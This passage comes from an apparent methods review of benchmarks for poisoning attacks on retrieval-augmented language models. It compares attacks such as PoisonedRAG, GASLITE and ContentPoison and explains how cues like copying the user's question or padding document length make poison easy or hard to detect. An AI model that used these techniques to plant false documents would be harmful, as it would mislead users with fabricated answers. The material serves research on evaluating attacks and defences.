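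Giving each attacker every target answer in turn prevents favouritism, but if some answers are much more believable than others, the test may still not show which attack is stronger. Suppose two attacks compete, one promoting a believable answer and the other an answer that the system never gives. The attack with the believable answer wins, so after they swap answers each has won half of the rounds, even if one attack is much stronger.

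The system may also give the target answer without any attack. To exclude such cases, Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 questions per dataset, ran the system without planted texts, removed the questions that already produced the target answer, and drew 100 from the rest. For attacks that aim at a refusal, this meant removing every question the system had declined to answer. Without an attack, the system answered 99% of the remaining Natural Questions items correctly, compared with 82% of those chosen for attacks that aim at a false answer. The two kinds of attack were therefore tested on different questions, so Zhang and colleagues claim fair comparisons only within each kind.

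A filter of this sort works only for the system on which the experimenter ran it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Contriever with ANCE, Phantom had an ASR of 35% on Natural Questions even though its retrieval F1 was 0.00. No planted text reached the generator, so the refusals must have had another cause. Zhang and colleagues mention that trigger phrases alone often made the model say it didn't know. An experimenter who changes any component needs to repeat the no-attack test and report the result beside ASR.

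Neither benchmark covers contested questions well. PoisonArena includes descriptive questions from MS MARCO, such as "What is DNA?", but these still have correct answers. Zhang and colleagues left out two attacks designed to shift opinions because the performance of these attacks depends heavily on the topic. Yet elections and product choices are the main reason to expect several attackers. On such questions, genuine sources already disagree and the model has no settled fact to rely on, so results for factual questions may not apply. Accuracy also has no clear meaning for contested questions. A benchmark could instead record how often the system favours each candidate or product without an attack and measure how far each attacker moves that share, much as Nestaas and colleagues did with recommendation rates for cameras.

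### When the attacker does not know the exact question

Chen and colleagues assume in their main tests that attackers know the user's exact words, but their paraphrase test uses wordings the attackers have not seen. The table compares ASR in the two settings, with Llama 3 8B as the generator.

| Attack | Exact wording: alone | Exact wording: random groups | New wordings: alone | New wordings: random groups |
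|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% | 81.3% | 49.5% |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84.2% | 12.3% | 87.4% | 7.3% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 73.8% | 7.6% | 72.9% | 12.4% |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% | 41.5% | 7.7% |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4% | 6.2% | 33.2% | 4.5% |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 0.8% | 24.0% | 0.1% |
| GARAG | 7.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 0.6% |

White-box PoisonedRAG has the highest attack success rate (ASR) alone, but in random groups its ASR drops to 7.3%, below that of the black-box version. This reversal is better evidence that competition can reorder attacks than any of the exact-wording results with five retrieved documents. It recurs with ten retrieved documents, where the white-box version has an ASR of 81% alone and 10% in groups, compared with 60% and 17% for the black-box version. Chen and colleagues also say that AdvDecoding overtakes white-box PoisonedRAG, but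 their ASRs of 7.7% and 7.3% are too close to rank one above the other.

Retrieval explains most of the reversal. In random groups, the black-box version's share of the top five rose from 10% with exact wordings to 23% with new ones, while the white-box version's fell from 18% to 13%. Wording tuned closely to a few phrasings probably loses some of its advantage on others, whereas an ordinary question stays close to its paraphrases. The loss doesn't show when there are no rivals, because the documents still outrank the genuine passages.

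Zhang and colleagues tested a larger change of wording. They had a model write a conversation that led up to each target question, with pronouns in place of names in the last turn. The system rewrote that turn as a complete question before it searched. Black-box PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 62% to 44%, and that of black-box prompt injection from 94% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the rewriting, but a simple paraphrase of the question had almost no effect on either attack. The earlier turns may have contributed by hinting at the correct answer, since the generator saw them and the model that wrote them had the answer in its instructions.

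Ben-Tov and Sharif go further and vary how much an attacker using GASLITE knows about the queries. In the setting they call "Knows What", the attacker knows the subject of the queries but not their wording. In "Knows [Almost] Nothing", the attacker targets a broad and varied set of unknown queries with at most 100 planted passages. They measure the share of queries for which a planted passage reaches the top ten. CorpusPoison stayed below 6% on every retriever, and a simpler method that stuffs passages with query text never reached even the top 100. GASLITE outperformed both, and it did better on Natural Questions than on MS MARCO, whose queries Ben-Tov and Sharif consider more challenging. They also simulate a perfect attack to show how much attacks could still improve. These results cover only retrieval, so they don't show whether the passages would change an answer. However, the levels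 of knowledge would be easy to add to a contest between attackers.

### Substring, model and human judges

The table gives Chen and colleagues' full comparison of automatic and human judging. The automatic method used only substring matching on Natural Questions and added GPT-3.5 as a judge on MS MARCO.

| Attack | Natural Questions: automatic | Natural Questions: human | MS MARCO: automatic | MS MARCO: human |
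|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 88% | 93% | 78% | 73% |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84% | 90% | 79% | 78% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 76% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| AdvDecoding | 50% | 50% | 56% | 55% |
| CorpusPoison | 49% | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| ContentPoison | 35% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| GARAG | 7% | 7% | 5% | 9% |

Chen and colleagues describe the automatic judge's error as mostly within 2% and around 5% at worst, but on Natural Questions it is five or six points for four of the seven attacks. The judge scores GASLITE five points too low on Natural Questions and five points too high on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO, human judges put white-box PoisonedRAG clearly ahead of GASLITE, while the automatic judge has the two almost level. Zou and colleagues found that substring matching usually gave higher rates than their own reading of the replies. Because the direction of the error varies, no standard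 correction would work, and people need to judge a sample of replies from each attack and dataset.

Substring matching misses an answer when the generator words it differently, for example "Mt Fuji" instead of "Mount Fuji". With several attackers, it also miscounts when one target answer contains another. If the targets are "York" and "New York", a reply of "New York" counts as a success for both attackers. The experimenter has to check that no target answer contains another target or the correct answer.

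A model can judge answers by meaning rather than spelling, but it makes its own errors. In RAG Security Bench, GPT-4o-mini writes the wrong answers, the planted texts for some attacks and the added correct texts, then answers the questions and judges the replies. If the model applies an unusual standard for which answers are equivalent, this may affect several stages. Using a judge from a different developer would reduce the risk. Publishing the raw replies would let other researchers judge them again, which is especially useful when a company changes or withdraws the judging model.

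### How much 100 questions can show

If an attack succeeds on a proportion p of n independent questions, the standard error of that proportion is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For a true rate of 50%, this is ten percentage points either way with 100 questions and 22 points with 20. The table gives intervals for some of the published results, calculated with Wilson's method, which is more accurate than this approximation for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The calculation treats each question as one trial.

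| Result on Natural Questions | Questions | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE, PoisonArena | 100 | 87% | 79–92% |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box), PoisonArena | 100 | 84% | 76–90% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box), PoisonArena | 100 | 74% | 64–81% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box), RAG Security Bench | 100 | 62% | 52–71% |
| ContentPoison, PoisonArena | 20 | 36% | 19–58% |

The gap between 74% and 62% for black-box PoisonedRAG could be largely due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 25 points. Both figures are much too far below the original 97% for chance to explain most of that difference.

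GASLITE's 87.2% and white-box PoisonedRAG's 84.2% are statistically indistinguishable, since the interval for their difference runs from about −7 to 13 points. An experimenter would need about 2,100 separate questions for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

Testing both attacks on the same questions helps because only the questions where their results differ then affect the comparison. But 100 questions would still be too few. Suppose the stronger attack succeeds on three questions where the other fails, and never the reverse. Under a sign test, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this one-sided is 25%. The split would have to be at least six to nil for that probability to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

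Running each question many times doesn't solve the problem. Some questions are easy to poison and others hard, so repeated runs on one question tend to give the same result. If n questions have m runs each, and the correlation between runs on the same question is ρ, the experiment is worth

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. The single-attacker figures in the paraphrase test are consistent with 3,000 runs per attack for most attacks: 100 questions, five new wordings and six wrong answers. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, these would be worth about 190 independent trials. The margin of error on white-box PoisonedRAG's 87.4% would then be nearly five points, not the one point that 3,000 independent trials would give, and its lead over GASLITE's 81.3% could be chance.

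Zhang and colleagues ran every test five times, reported the average and omitted the variance because it was small. That variance measures how much the generator's answers change between runs on a fixed set of questions, but not how much the result would change with different questions. Resampling whole questions, with all their runs, gives an interval that accounts for both.

### Unequal sets of questions

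Chen and colleagues ran ContentPoison, a slow attack, on only 20 questions, so its opponents in paired tests were limited to the same 20. AdvDecoding succeeded on 49% of 100 questions alone, but on 61% when paired with ContentPoison. Competition can't plausibly explain the increase, because ContentPoison supplied less than 1% of the retrieved documents in that pairing, so the generator received almost the same texts as it would have without a rival. The 20 questions must have been easier. All six of ContentPoison's opponents scored higher against it than alone, but the other five gained only one to four points.

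A difference of 12 points is not surprising in a sample of 20, where the standard error is about 11, but it distorts the comparison. ContentPoison's 36% comes from questions that seem easier than average, so it may be further behind CorpusPoison's 41% than the table suggests. AdvDecoding's average over its six opponents also includes one result from an easier test. The experimenter can fix both problems without new runs by recalculating every attack's score on the 20 shared questions and using only those scores when comparing an attack with ContentPoison.

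### Held-out questions and fixed versions

Once a benchmark's questions are public, developers can adjust an attack until it works on those 100. Rewording the questions only partly prevents this, because the facts, wrong answers and nearby passages stay the same. A stricter benchmark would publish one set of questions for development and keep another hidden for scoring. Generating an attack document requires the question, or at least its subject, so the organisers would have to run the attack code on the hidden set themselves. They would also need to replace hidden questions periodically, because every published score reveals a little about them.

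The corpus needs a version number as well as a name. "Natural Questions" could mean the standard corpus or either of Zhang and colleagues' expansions, and black-box PoisonedRAG's ASR ranges from 62% to 3% across the three. The expansions also depend on the target questions, because Zhang and colleagues added correct texts only for those. A team that drew its own 100 questions and searched the medium expansion would find almost no extra evidence for them, so its results would resemble those for the original corpus.

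Correct answers can change over time too. A newer generator may have been trained on text about events that happened after the corpus was compiled, and give an up-to-date answer that the judge marks as wrong. Each release should therefore include fixed versions of the texts, chunks, questions, correct answers and target answers, and state the date to which the facts apply. Chen and colleagues have deposited PoisonArena's code in Zenodo, a public research archive. Archiving the planted documents and the generator's replies there too would let other teams change one component at a time and measure how much of a difference in ASR that component explains.

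## Attack budgets, access and tuning

A benchmark can give every attacker the same corpus, questions and judge and still compare attackers with very different access and computing time. In PoisonArena, each attacker may plant five documents per question, but GASLITE needs the retriever's weights, AdvDecoding needs the generator's internal states, and ContentPoison needs more than an hour on a graphics processor (GPU) for each question, while black-box PoisonedRAG needs none of these.

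Researchers who study poisoned training data met the same problem some years earlier. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated the original tests of four attacks on image classifiers. Those tests had allowed from 5 to 800 poisoned images, and the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which is routine in practice, cut the success rate of Feature Collision from 92% to 51% and that of Convex Polytope from 88% to 19%. The paper that introduced Convex Polytope had compared these two attacks under different limits on how far each could alter an image.

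Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested the attacks under the same limits. With white-box access, Convex Polytope had a higher success rate than Feature Collision on CIFAR-10 images (33% against 22%) but a lower one on TinyImageNet (14% against 49%). They concluded that the attacks are "not easily ranked".

### What a document limit leaves open

In PoisonArena, Chen and colleagues limit the length of the text that supports the wrong answer, but not the wording that gets the document retrieved. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's standard setting, GASLITE adds 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of tuned wording, whereas black-box PoisonedRAG adds only a copy of the question. If PoisonArena uses that setting, GASLITE has several times as much text as PoisonedRAG to influence the retriever.

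Ben-Tov and Sharif gave every method 100 tokens in their own comparison. On Contriever, GASLITE's passages had an average similarity score of 3.45 with the target query, compared with 1.41 for passages stuffed with copies of the query and 1.32 for CorpusPoison. Extra length therefore can't be the whole reason for GASLITE's advantage. CorpusPoison also had access to the corpus and the passages that answer the target queries, while GASLITE did not, which makes GASLITE's higher score more convincing.

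A document limit also needs a sensible unit. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share of a training set at 1% and varied the size of the set, success rates followed no consistent trend, and the curves for two attacks crossed. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned examples worked equally well among 50,000 and three million training examples. Percentages are even less informative in retrieval, because planted documents compete only with the passages closest to the question. Five documents are 0.0002% of the Natural Questions corpus, but it is more useful to know that five planted documents are competing for five places in the retrieved results. A benchmark also has to state which queries the limit covers. Ben-Tov and Sharif allow ten passages for all queries about a subject such as Harry Potter, while a limit of five per question allows 500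 for a set of 100 questions.

Computing time is harder to equalise. White-box PoisonedRAG takes 265 seconds per question on one GPU, and ContentPoison takes 4,942. A 265-second limit would leave ContentPoison with about 5% of its usual time. Raising the limit to 4,942 seconds would not help black-box PoisonedRAG, which has nothing to optimise.

Experimenters can at least give every attack the same starting conditions. *Divide and Doubt* compares its attack with PoisonedRAG using the same writing model, questions, target answers, corpus, retriever, and numbers of planted and retrieved documents. When methods need different access, experimenters can report the differences. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) list what each of their 13 attacks assumes the attacker knows about the corpus, retriever, language model and query.

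### More attackers or more poison?

In PoisonArena, each new attacker adds five poisoned documents, so more attackers also means more poison. Suppose two of every five poisoned documents outrank the genuine passages for a question, and the system retrieves five documents.

| Arrangement | Planted | Outrank the genuine passages | Documents the generator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker with 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 false, 3 genuine |
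| One attacker with 20 | 20 | 8 | 5 false, all for one answer |
| Four attackers with 5 each, same target answer | 20 | 8 | 5 false, all for one answer |
| Four attackers with 5 each, different target answers | 20 | 8 | 5 false, for conflicting answers |

PoisonArena compares the top row with the bottom row. From top to bottom, the planted documents start to contradict each other and the genuine passages disappear. The contradictions probably lower each attacker's success, and losing the genuine passages probably raises it, so the comparison can't measure either effect separately.

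A fixed total of 20 documents means comparing one attacker who has 20 with four who have five each. This keeps the amount of poison constant, but each of the four has only a quarter of the single attacker's documents. Comparing the last two rows avoids both problems, because only the target answers differ.

The extra poison matters less when the system retrieves five documents and one attack can fill all five places, as the strongest attacks in PoisonArena nearly do. It matters more in Chen and colleagues' test, which retrieves ten documents, because one attacker with five documents leaves at least five places for genuine passages, while two attackers can fill all ten. The fall in success from one attacker to two may therefore understate the effect of competition.

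Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, kept the total attack budget fixed as the number of attackers changed. They studied backdoors in image classifiers, where an attacker adds a pattern to some training images so that the model later gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. The attackers together supplied 60% of the training images, in equal shares, and each added its pattern to 20% of its own images, so poisoned images always made up 12% of the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a single attacker succeeded 95% of the time, while each of five attackers succeeded between 5% and 13% of the time.

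Datta and colleagues list one target label for all five attackers in this test, so conflicting aims can't explain the fall. Smaller shares and interference between the patterns are the likely causes. In another test with two attackers, the success rates were 45% and 53% when both wanted the same label, and 27% and 33% when they wanted different ones. A retrieval benchmark also needs to compare attackers who share an aim with attackers whose aims differ.

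Their results also show how much a small inequality in budget can matter in a contest. When one of the five attackers raised its poison setting from 0.2 to 0.4, its success on MNIST rose from 13% to 98%, and none of the others exceeded 25%. When all five raised the setting to 0.9, none exceeded about 3%. Datta and colleagues conclude that attackers can't make up for their rivals' interference by adding poison, but this is true only if everyone adds it. (The setting also controls the size and density of the pattern, so the number of poisoned images was not the only thing that changed.)

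### Changing a method to fit the benchmark

Some methods need changes before they can take part in a contest at all, and the changes can decide how they do.

Chen and colleagues write that they joined the wrong answer to CorpusPoison's tuned wording, but elsewhere they describe the added misinformation as "semantically complete", so it isn't clear whether they added a bare answer or a supporting sentence. The difference could be large, since CorpusPoison might have beaten both versions of PoisonedRAG if it had used PoisonedRAG's supporting text. In their retrieval tests, Ben-Tov and Sharif gave every attack the same kind of message, so only the tuned wording differed.

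The changes to GARAG are larger. The original method puts typing errors into documents already in the corpus. PoisonArena's attackers may not edit existing documents, so Chen and colleagues add the altered copy as a new document and keep the original. The generator can then receive both, and the clean original may supply the correct answer that the typing errors were meant to obscure. For this reason, and because stray wrong answers also count as successes for GARAG, its 7% success rate is a poor measure of the attack that Cho and colleagues designed.

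Chen and colleagues gave ContentPoison a new objective and repeated access to the language model during tuning. They also put the best piece of tuned wording that the original method found into several documents with different supporting texts. This may save computing time, but documents that share tuned wording are likely to succeed or fail together at retrieval.

These changes are reasonable, and without them a benchmark would include only a few attacks. It would be fairer to report the results under the names of the adapted versions and, where possible, to give each attack's score in its original setting beside its benchmark score. A large gap would indicate that the adaptation had weakened the attack.

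### Reading a rival's documents

In a side experiment by Chen and colleagues, the second of two attackers could read the first one's documents. The order in which documents enter a corpus does not affect the retriever, so any effect of going second must come from what the second attacker learns from those documents. The results are most striking for ContentPoison against CorpusPoison.

| Arrangement | ContentPoison's ASR |
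|---|---|
| No rival | 36% |
| Both plant at the same time | 10% |
| ContentPoison plants first | 0% |
| ContentPoison plants second | 40% |

These figures come from only 20 questions. If each question counts as one trial, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.003 for the gap between 0% and 40%, about 0.06 for the gap between 10% and 40%, and 0.49 for the gap between 0% and 10%. Knowledge of the rival's documents probably helped ContentPoison, but the apparent harm from going first could easily be noise.

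There is another reason to suspect noise. According to Chen and colleagues, only white-box PoisonedRAG, ContentPoison and GARAG use information about the corpus. If so, CorpusPoison produces the same documents whether or not it goes second, and ContentPoison sees the same clean corpus when it goes first as when both plant at once. The two arrangements would be identical. (They might differ if CorpusPoison can read the corpus, as it could in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests.)

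Chen and colleagues conclude that extra knowledge can't make up for weaknesses in a method's design. But they also say that four of the seven methods have no way to use that knowledge. For those four, the test can't show whether the knowledge is useless or the method just ignores it.

The three methods that use the corpus reportedly need "significantly more time" when they go second. The published times, in seconds per question on one GPU, don't support this as a general claim.

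| Attack | No rival | After GASLITE | After PoisonedRAG (white-box) | After PoisonedRAG (black-box) | After AdvDecoding | After CorpusPoison | After ContentPoison | After GARAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 265 | 4,155 | – | 234 | 283 | 540 | 112 | 121 |
| ContentPoison | 4,942 | 2,799 | 3,665 | 1,074 | 1,066 | 1,712 | – | 4,157 |
| GARAG | 240 | 480 | 315 | 232 | 172 | 389 | 345 | – |

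The time falls in 11 of the 18 cases. ContentPoison takes 16% to 78% less time after each rival than it does alone. After CorpusPoison, it takes about a third of the time and succeeds slightly more often. The claim holds for white-box PoisonedRAG after GASLITE, where the time rises almost sixteenfold, and for GARAG after most rivals.

Letting white-box PoisonedRAG use the corpus departs from Zou and colleagues' setup, in which the attacker could not read the corpus. Two benchmarks could both list the method as "white-box" and still give it different access.

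### Settings chosen without rivals

Every attack has settings, such as the length of the tuned wording and the number of optimisation steps. They give rise to an objection to PoisonArena's rankings:

1. Chen and colleagues ran each method with settings that its developers had chosen for tests without rivals.
2. The best settings may be different when there are rivals.
3. The contests therefore rank particular tuned versions, and other settings could produce a different ranking of the same methods.

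The first premise holds because Chen and colleagues state that they used the best settings from the original papers unchanged. For the methods they adapted, those settings may not be the best even when there is only one attacker.

The second premise is plausible, and white-box PoisonedRAG may be an example. Its running time depends on how highly the existing documents rank, which suggests that tuning continues until its own documents outrank them. A narrow lead over the genuine passages is enough only when no other attacker is competing. GASLITE instead runs for a fixed number of rounds and makes the similarity as high as it can, even when a lower similarity would be enough.

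But more tuning alone apparently isn't enough for PoisonedRAG to beat GASLITE. Chen and colleagues report that GASLITE stayed dominant in either order, even though PoisonedRAG spent over an hour per question when it went second. A different combination of settings might do better, but this result suggests that GASLITE would still rank first. The order of the methods below it is less certain because several of them are close together.

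Studies of poisoned training data give the premise some support. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), a single-pixel backdoor failed completely on a set of traffic-sign images when it was the only attack, but succeeded over 90% of the time alongside others. The paper recommends that attack developers consider the multi-attack setting. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) designs a backdoor, Mirage, for rival attackers who don't cooperate in federated learning, where many participants train one model together. With three attackers and no defence, Mirage had an average success rate of over 99%. Four older methods averaged 31% to 53%, and their most successful attacker was about 80 percentage points or more ahead of the least successful.

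A fifth older method, A3FL, also averaged over 99%, which weakens the case for designing attacks with rivals in mind. In addition, backdoor attackers can all succeed at once, whereas attackers targeting the same question compete for a few places in the retrieved results and usually for a single answer.

One reply to the objection is that real attackers may not know their rivals. Someone who runs a published attack with its default settings is a realistic adversary, and contests between default versions show what happens when several such people target the same question. This supports using PoisonArena to simulate unsophisticated attackers, but it doesn't establish which method is best. An attacker can also expect competition without knowing the competitors, and choose settings accordingly. That expectation would be natural if, as Chen and colleagues suggest, dozens of attackers may target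 a single query.

To measure how much the tuning matters, an experimenter could divide the questions into a development set and a test set, then tune every method twice on the development set with equal effort, once alone and once against a group of rivals. Both versions of each method would then compete on the test questions, preferably against at least one rival that was absent during tuning. If the methods finish in the same order with both kinds of tuning, the objection has little practical importance. If the order changes, the published ranking holds only for the default settings.

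A comparison that gives each attack equal tuning effort would need to define effort. Testing 20 combinations of settings on 20 questions would take about 29 GPU hours for white-box PoisonedRAG and about 549 for ContentPoison. Slow methods benefit if every attack gets the same number of trials, and fast ones benefit if every attack gets the same GPU hours. The experimenter should therefore run the comparison both ways, or at least report both the number of trials and the GPU hours.

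### The attack tax

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attack's success means little without its cost, which they call the "attack tax". They give each method seven scores, where a higher score is better for the attacker:

- performance, which combines five measures of success and retrieval
- access to the language model: 1 for none, 0.5 for repeated queries, 0 for internal access
- access to the retriever: 1 for black-box, 0 for white-box
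- access to the corpus: 1 for none, 0.5 for partial, 0 for full
- computing time
- variety among the planted documents
- fluency of the planted documents

The seven scores are plotted on a chart and not added up, which is sensible. But the performance score is itself a sum of five rescaled measures. If rescaling gives the weakest method 0 and the strongest 1 on each measure, black-box PoisonedRAG scores 2.15 out of 5 in the main results and AdvDecoding scores 2.02. AdvDecoding is ahead on both measures of competitive success, so the sum hides the one reversal in the main results. GARAG (0.34) also scores almost as high as ContentPoison (0.38) because its documents are easier to retrieve, even though ContentPoison succeeds five times as often when each attacks alone.

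Rescaled scores also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. In a comparison of white-box PoisonedRAG, black-box PoisonedRAG, GARAG and ContentPoison, white-box PoisonedRAG scores 0.95 for speed if we assume that the black-box version needs almost no GPU time. Without ContentPoison, white-box PoisonedRAG is the slowest of the remaining three and scores 0, although it still takes 265 seconds. The access scores also assume, without support, that repeated queries are exactly halfway between no access and internal access. An attacker who has no internal access can't use a method that requires it, however well that method scores on other criteria.

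Schwarzschild and colleagues report results separately for each level of access instead of averaging them. On CIFAR-10, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 85% of white-box trials, far more than any other attack. Its black-box success rate was 8.5%, slightly below that of an attack that had succeeded in only 10% of white-box trials. An average would have put Bullseye Polytope well ahead and misled readers interested in black-box attacks.

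The next table arranges PoisonArena's main results similarly. It leaves out GARAG and ContentPoison, whose results depend on a special definition of success and a smaller set of questions. For who reads the corpus, it follows Chen and colleagues' account.

| Access beyond adding documents | Attack | ASR alone | ASR in random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 74% | 8% |
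| Retriever queries and generator internals | AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |
| Retriever weights | GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| Retriever weights | CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% |
| Retriever weights and corpus information | PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84% | 12% |

Only the top row applies directly to an outsider who faces a secret retriever and a closed language model. When attacking alone, that outsider scores 13 percentage points below GASLITE, a small loss for an attack that needs no access. The 8% in random groups is harder to interpret because the rivals in those groups often had the retriever's weights. It shows how an outsider fares against better-equipped attackers, but not how several outsiders would fare against each other. Measuring that would require contests within each level of access, repeated with different document limits, such as one, five and ten per attacker.

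## How poison sets inflate detection results

Black-box PoisonedRAG starts each planted document with the target question, so a filter that removed every document containing the user's question would catch this attack almost every time, without checking whether anything in the document was true. The filter would miss false documents that left the question out, but a test that used only black-box PoisonedRAG would not reveal this.

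In the October preprint *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) argue that near-perfect detection in published tests often comes from cues like this one, which reflect how an experimenter built the poisoned documents, not the claims in them. They propose two measurements that reveal such cues before anyone runs a defence.

### Containment and length overlap

Verbatim containment is the share of poisoned documents that contain the target question word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. Length overlap is the share of poisoned documents whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean corpus. High containment or low overlap gives a detector an easy cue.

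Suppose the question is "What is the highest mountain?" and the 5th and 95th percentiles of document length in the clean corpus are 40 and 180 words. An attacker plants four documents.

| Document begins | Words | Contains the question | Within 40–180 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the highest mountain? Mount Fuji…" | 30 | Yes | No |
| "WHAT IS THE HIGHEST MOUNTAIN: surveyors…" | 36 | Yes | No |
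| "What is the highest mountain? New data…" | 52 | Yes | Yes |
| "Which mountain is highest? Mount Fuji…" | 61 | No | Yes |

Containment is 3/4 and length overlap is 2/4. The last document contains the same question in different words, so it doesn't count towards containment, although a retriever would probably rank it highly too.

Length overlap is a coarse measure. PoisonedRAG's poisoned passages for Natural Questions all fall within the clean length range, so their overlap is 1.00, but they are typically about 37 words long and the clean passages about 81. A detector that ranked passages only by shortness would still place a poisoned passage above a clean one about four times in five. An overlap of zero can also reflect the corpus more than the attack. Kumar and Sahaym cut their legal contracts into chunks of exactly 150 words, so a planted document of any other length falls outside the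 range.

### The poison in published tests

Zou and colleagues' released code adds the question to each PoisonedRAG passage, but their archive stores the passages without it. Two teams could both say that they used PoisonedRAG's texts, but the team that used the code could report a containment of 1.00 and the team that used the archive 0.00.

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences to find out what kind of poison each had used:

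- Eight verifiably used poison that contained the target question. Three of these had copied the relevant line of PoisonedRAG's code.
- Five had a length or repetition cue instead. Some repeated a false passage up to ten times. In the test of D-SCAN, a detector based on the generator's attention, poisoned documents had 119 to 162 words and every clean chunk had 100, so word count alone separated them almost perfectly.
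- Two used poison without the question, made of tuned wording or rewritten genuine passages.
- Six did not publish enough information to tell.

The survey counts the cues available to defences, whether or not the defences used them. RobustRAG, for example, is one of the four defences tested on repeated text, but it aggregates answers rather than detecting poison.

According to the survey, 12 of the 21 evaluations give no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. The survey's table marks ten evaluations "No" and has mixed entries for three others, so the total must include two of those three. Three evaluations removed the question from the poison but reported only attack success. Attack designers also know that the question's presence in a document can reveal poison, since *CamoDocs* (2026) includes a detector that checks each document for the user's question or a close paraphrase.

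### Ranking documents and deciding which to remove

Many detectors give each document a suspicion score and remove any that score above a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike the miss rate and the false-positive rate, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The threshold that a defence uses in practice is its operating point.

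Suppose a detector removes documents that score above 0.5. Of 20 clean documents, 19 score below 0.10 and one scores 0.32. Five poisoned documents all score above 0.95 because they contain an obvious cue. When the experimenter removes the cue, their scores fall to 0.40, 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Poison | AUROC | Miss rate at 0.5 | False-positive rate at 0.5 | Miss rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
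|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the cue | 0.98 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without the cue, the poisoned document still scores higher in 98 of the 100 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean document. But all five poisoned documents score below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector keeps them. A threshold of 0.15 would remove all five, along with one of the 20 clean documents. A reader who saw only AUROC would think the detector had barely changed.

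The last column uses a matched false-positive rate, which means the experimenter sets each detector's threshold so that all of them remove the same share of clean documents. Without matching, a detector that removed every document would have a perfect miss rate of zero.

### Removing only the question

In their best-controlled experiment, Kumar and Sahaym took the poison passages that Zou and colleagues released and added them to a Natural Questions corpus of 24,295 documents. They did this once with the target question in front of each passage and once without it, and changed nothing else. The retriever returned 99% of the passages with the question and 93% without it. In the table, "question-only" is a reference detector that checks little besides whether a document contains the question.

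| Detector | With question: miss / false-positive rate | AUROC | Without question: miss / false-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 0.953 | 76.3% / 6.1% | 0.758 |
| Perplexity | 100% / 0.5% | 0.773 | 100% / 0.5% | 0.729 |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% / 14.9% | – | 7.0% / 15.3% | – |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | – | 17.2% / 11.7% | – |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own filter | 1.5% / 1.0% | 1.000 | 11.8% / 1.4% | 0.990 |
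| Question-only | 0% / 2.5% | 1.000 | 88.2% / 2.3% | 0.718 |

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, which is distinct from GuardRAG. RAGuard splits each retrieved document in half and calculates each half's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. It removes the document if the halves differ unusually in perplexity or if either value is very high. It also removes documents that are unusually similar to the query. RAGuard depends on poisoned documents containing a copy of the question, because the copy raises their similarity to the query and may make the first half of a document unlike the second.

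A different threshold would not have prevented RAGuard's decline. At a matched false-positive rate of 5%, its miss rate still rose from 22% to 80%, because the ranking had deteriorated as well. The increase is also too large to be explained by the small sample of 40 questions. Even if the passages for each question were always all detected or all missed, each miss rate would have a margin of error of only about 13 percentage points.

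The question-only detector did better than RAGuard when the question was present. If a defence can't beat this detector, its results don't show that it uses anything else in the text. Kumar and Sahaym's own filter, a small neural network trained on poison from other question sets, still performed well without the question. They attribute this to the shortness of the released passages, not to any ability to judge content.

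Among the published filters that score documents individually, only RAGuard shows a large fall in detection when the question is removed from the poisoned passages. Perplexity filtering already missed every passage that contained the question. A near-duplicate filter, which gives no score, went from missing 68% of passages to missing 99%.

It is fair for a defence to check for the question, since the question is part of the real attack. But that gives little reason to expect the check to stop other attacks. In Zou and colleagues' own test, forged texts without the question still succeeded on most of the Natural Questions items.

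### The length cue in a medical corpus

Kumar and Sahaym's medical corpus has 21,000 documents from PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The poisoned documents were all shorter than the normal range, so a detector that used only length made no errors. To remove this cue, Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned documents to match the lengths of clean ones. They tried three kinds of padding: ordinary sentences from the clean corpus, the same sentences with the words shuffled, and made-up words.

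| Detector | Miss rate, original length | Padded with ordinary sentences | Padded with shuffled words | Padded with made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% | 0% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 51.9% | 0% | 0% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
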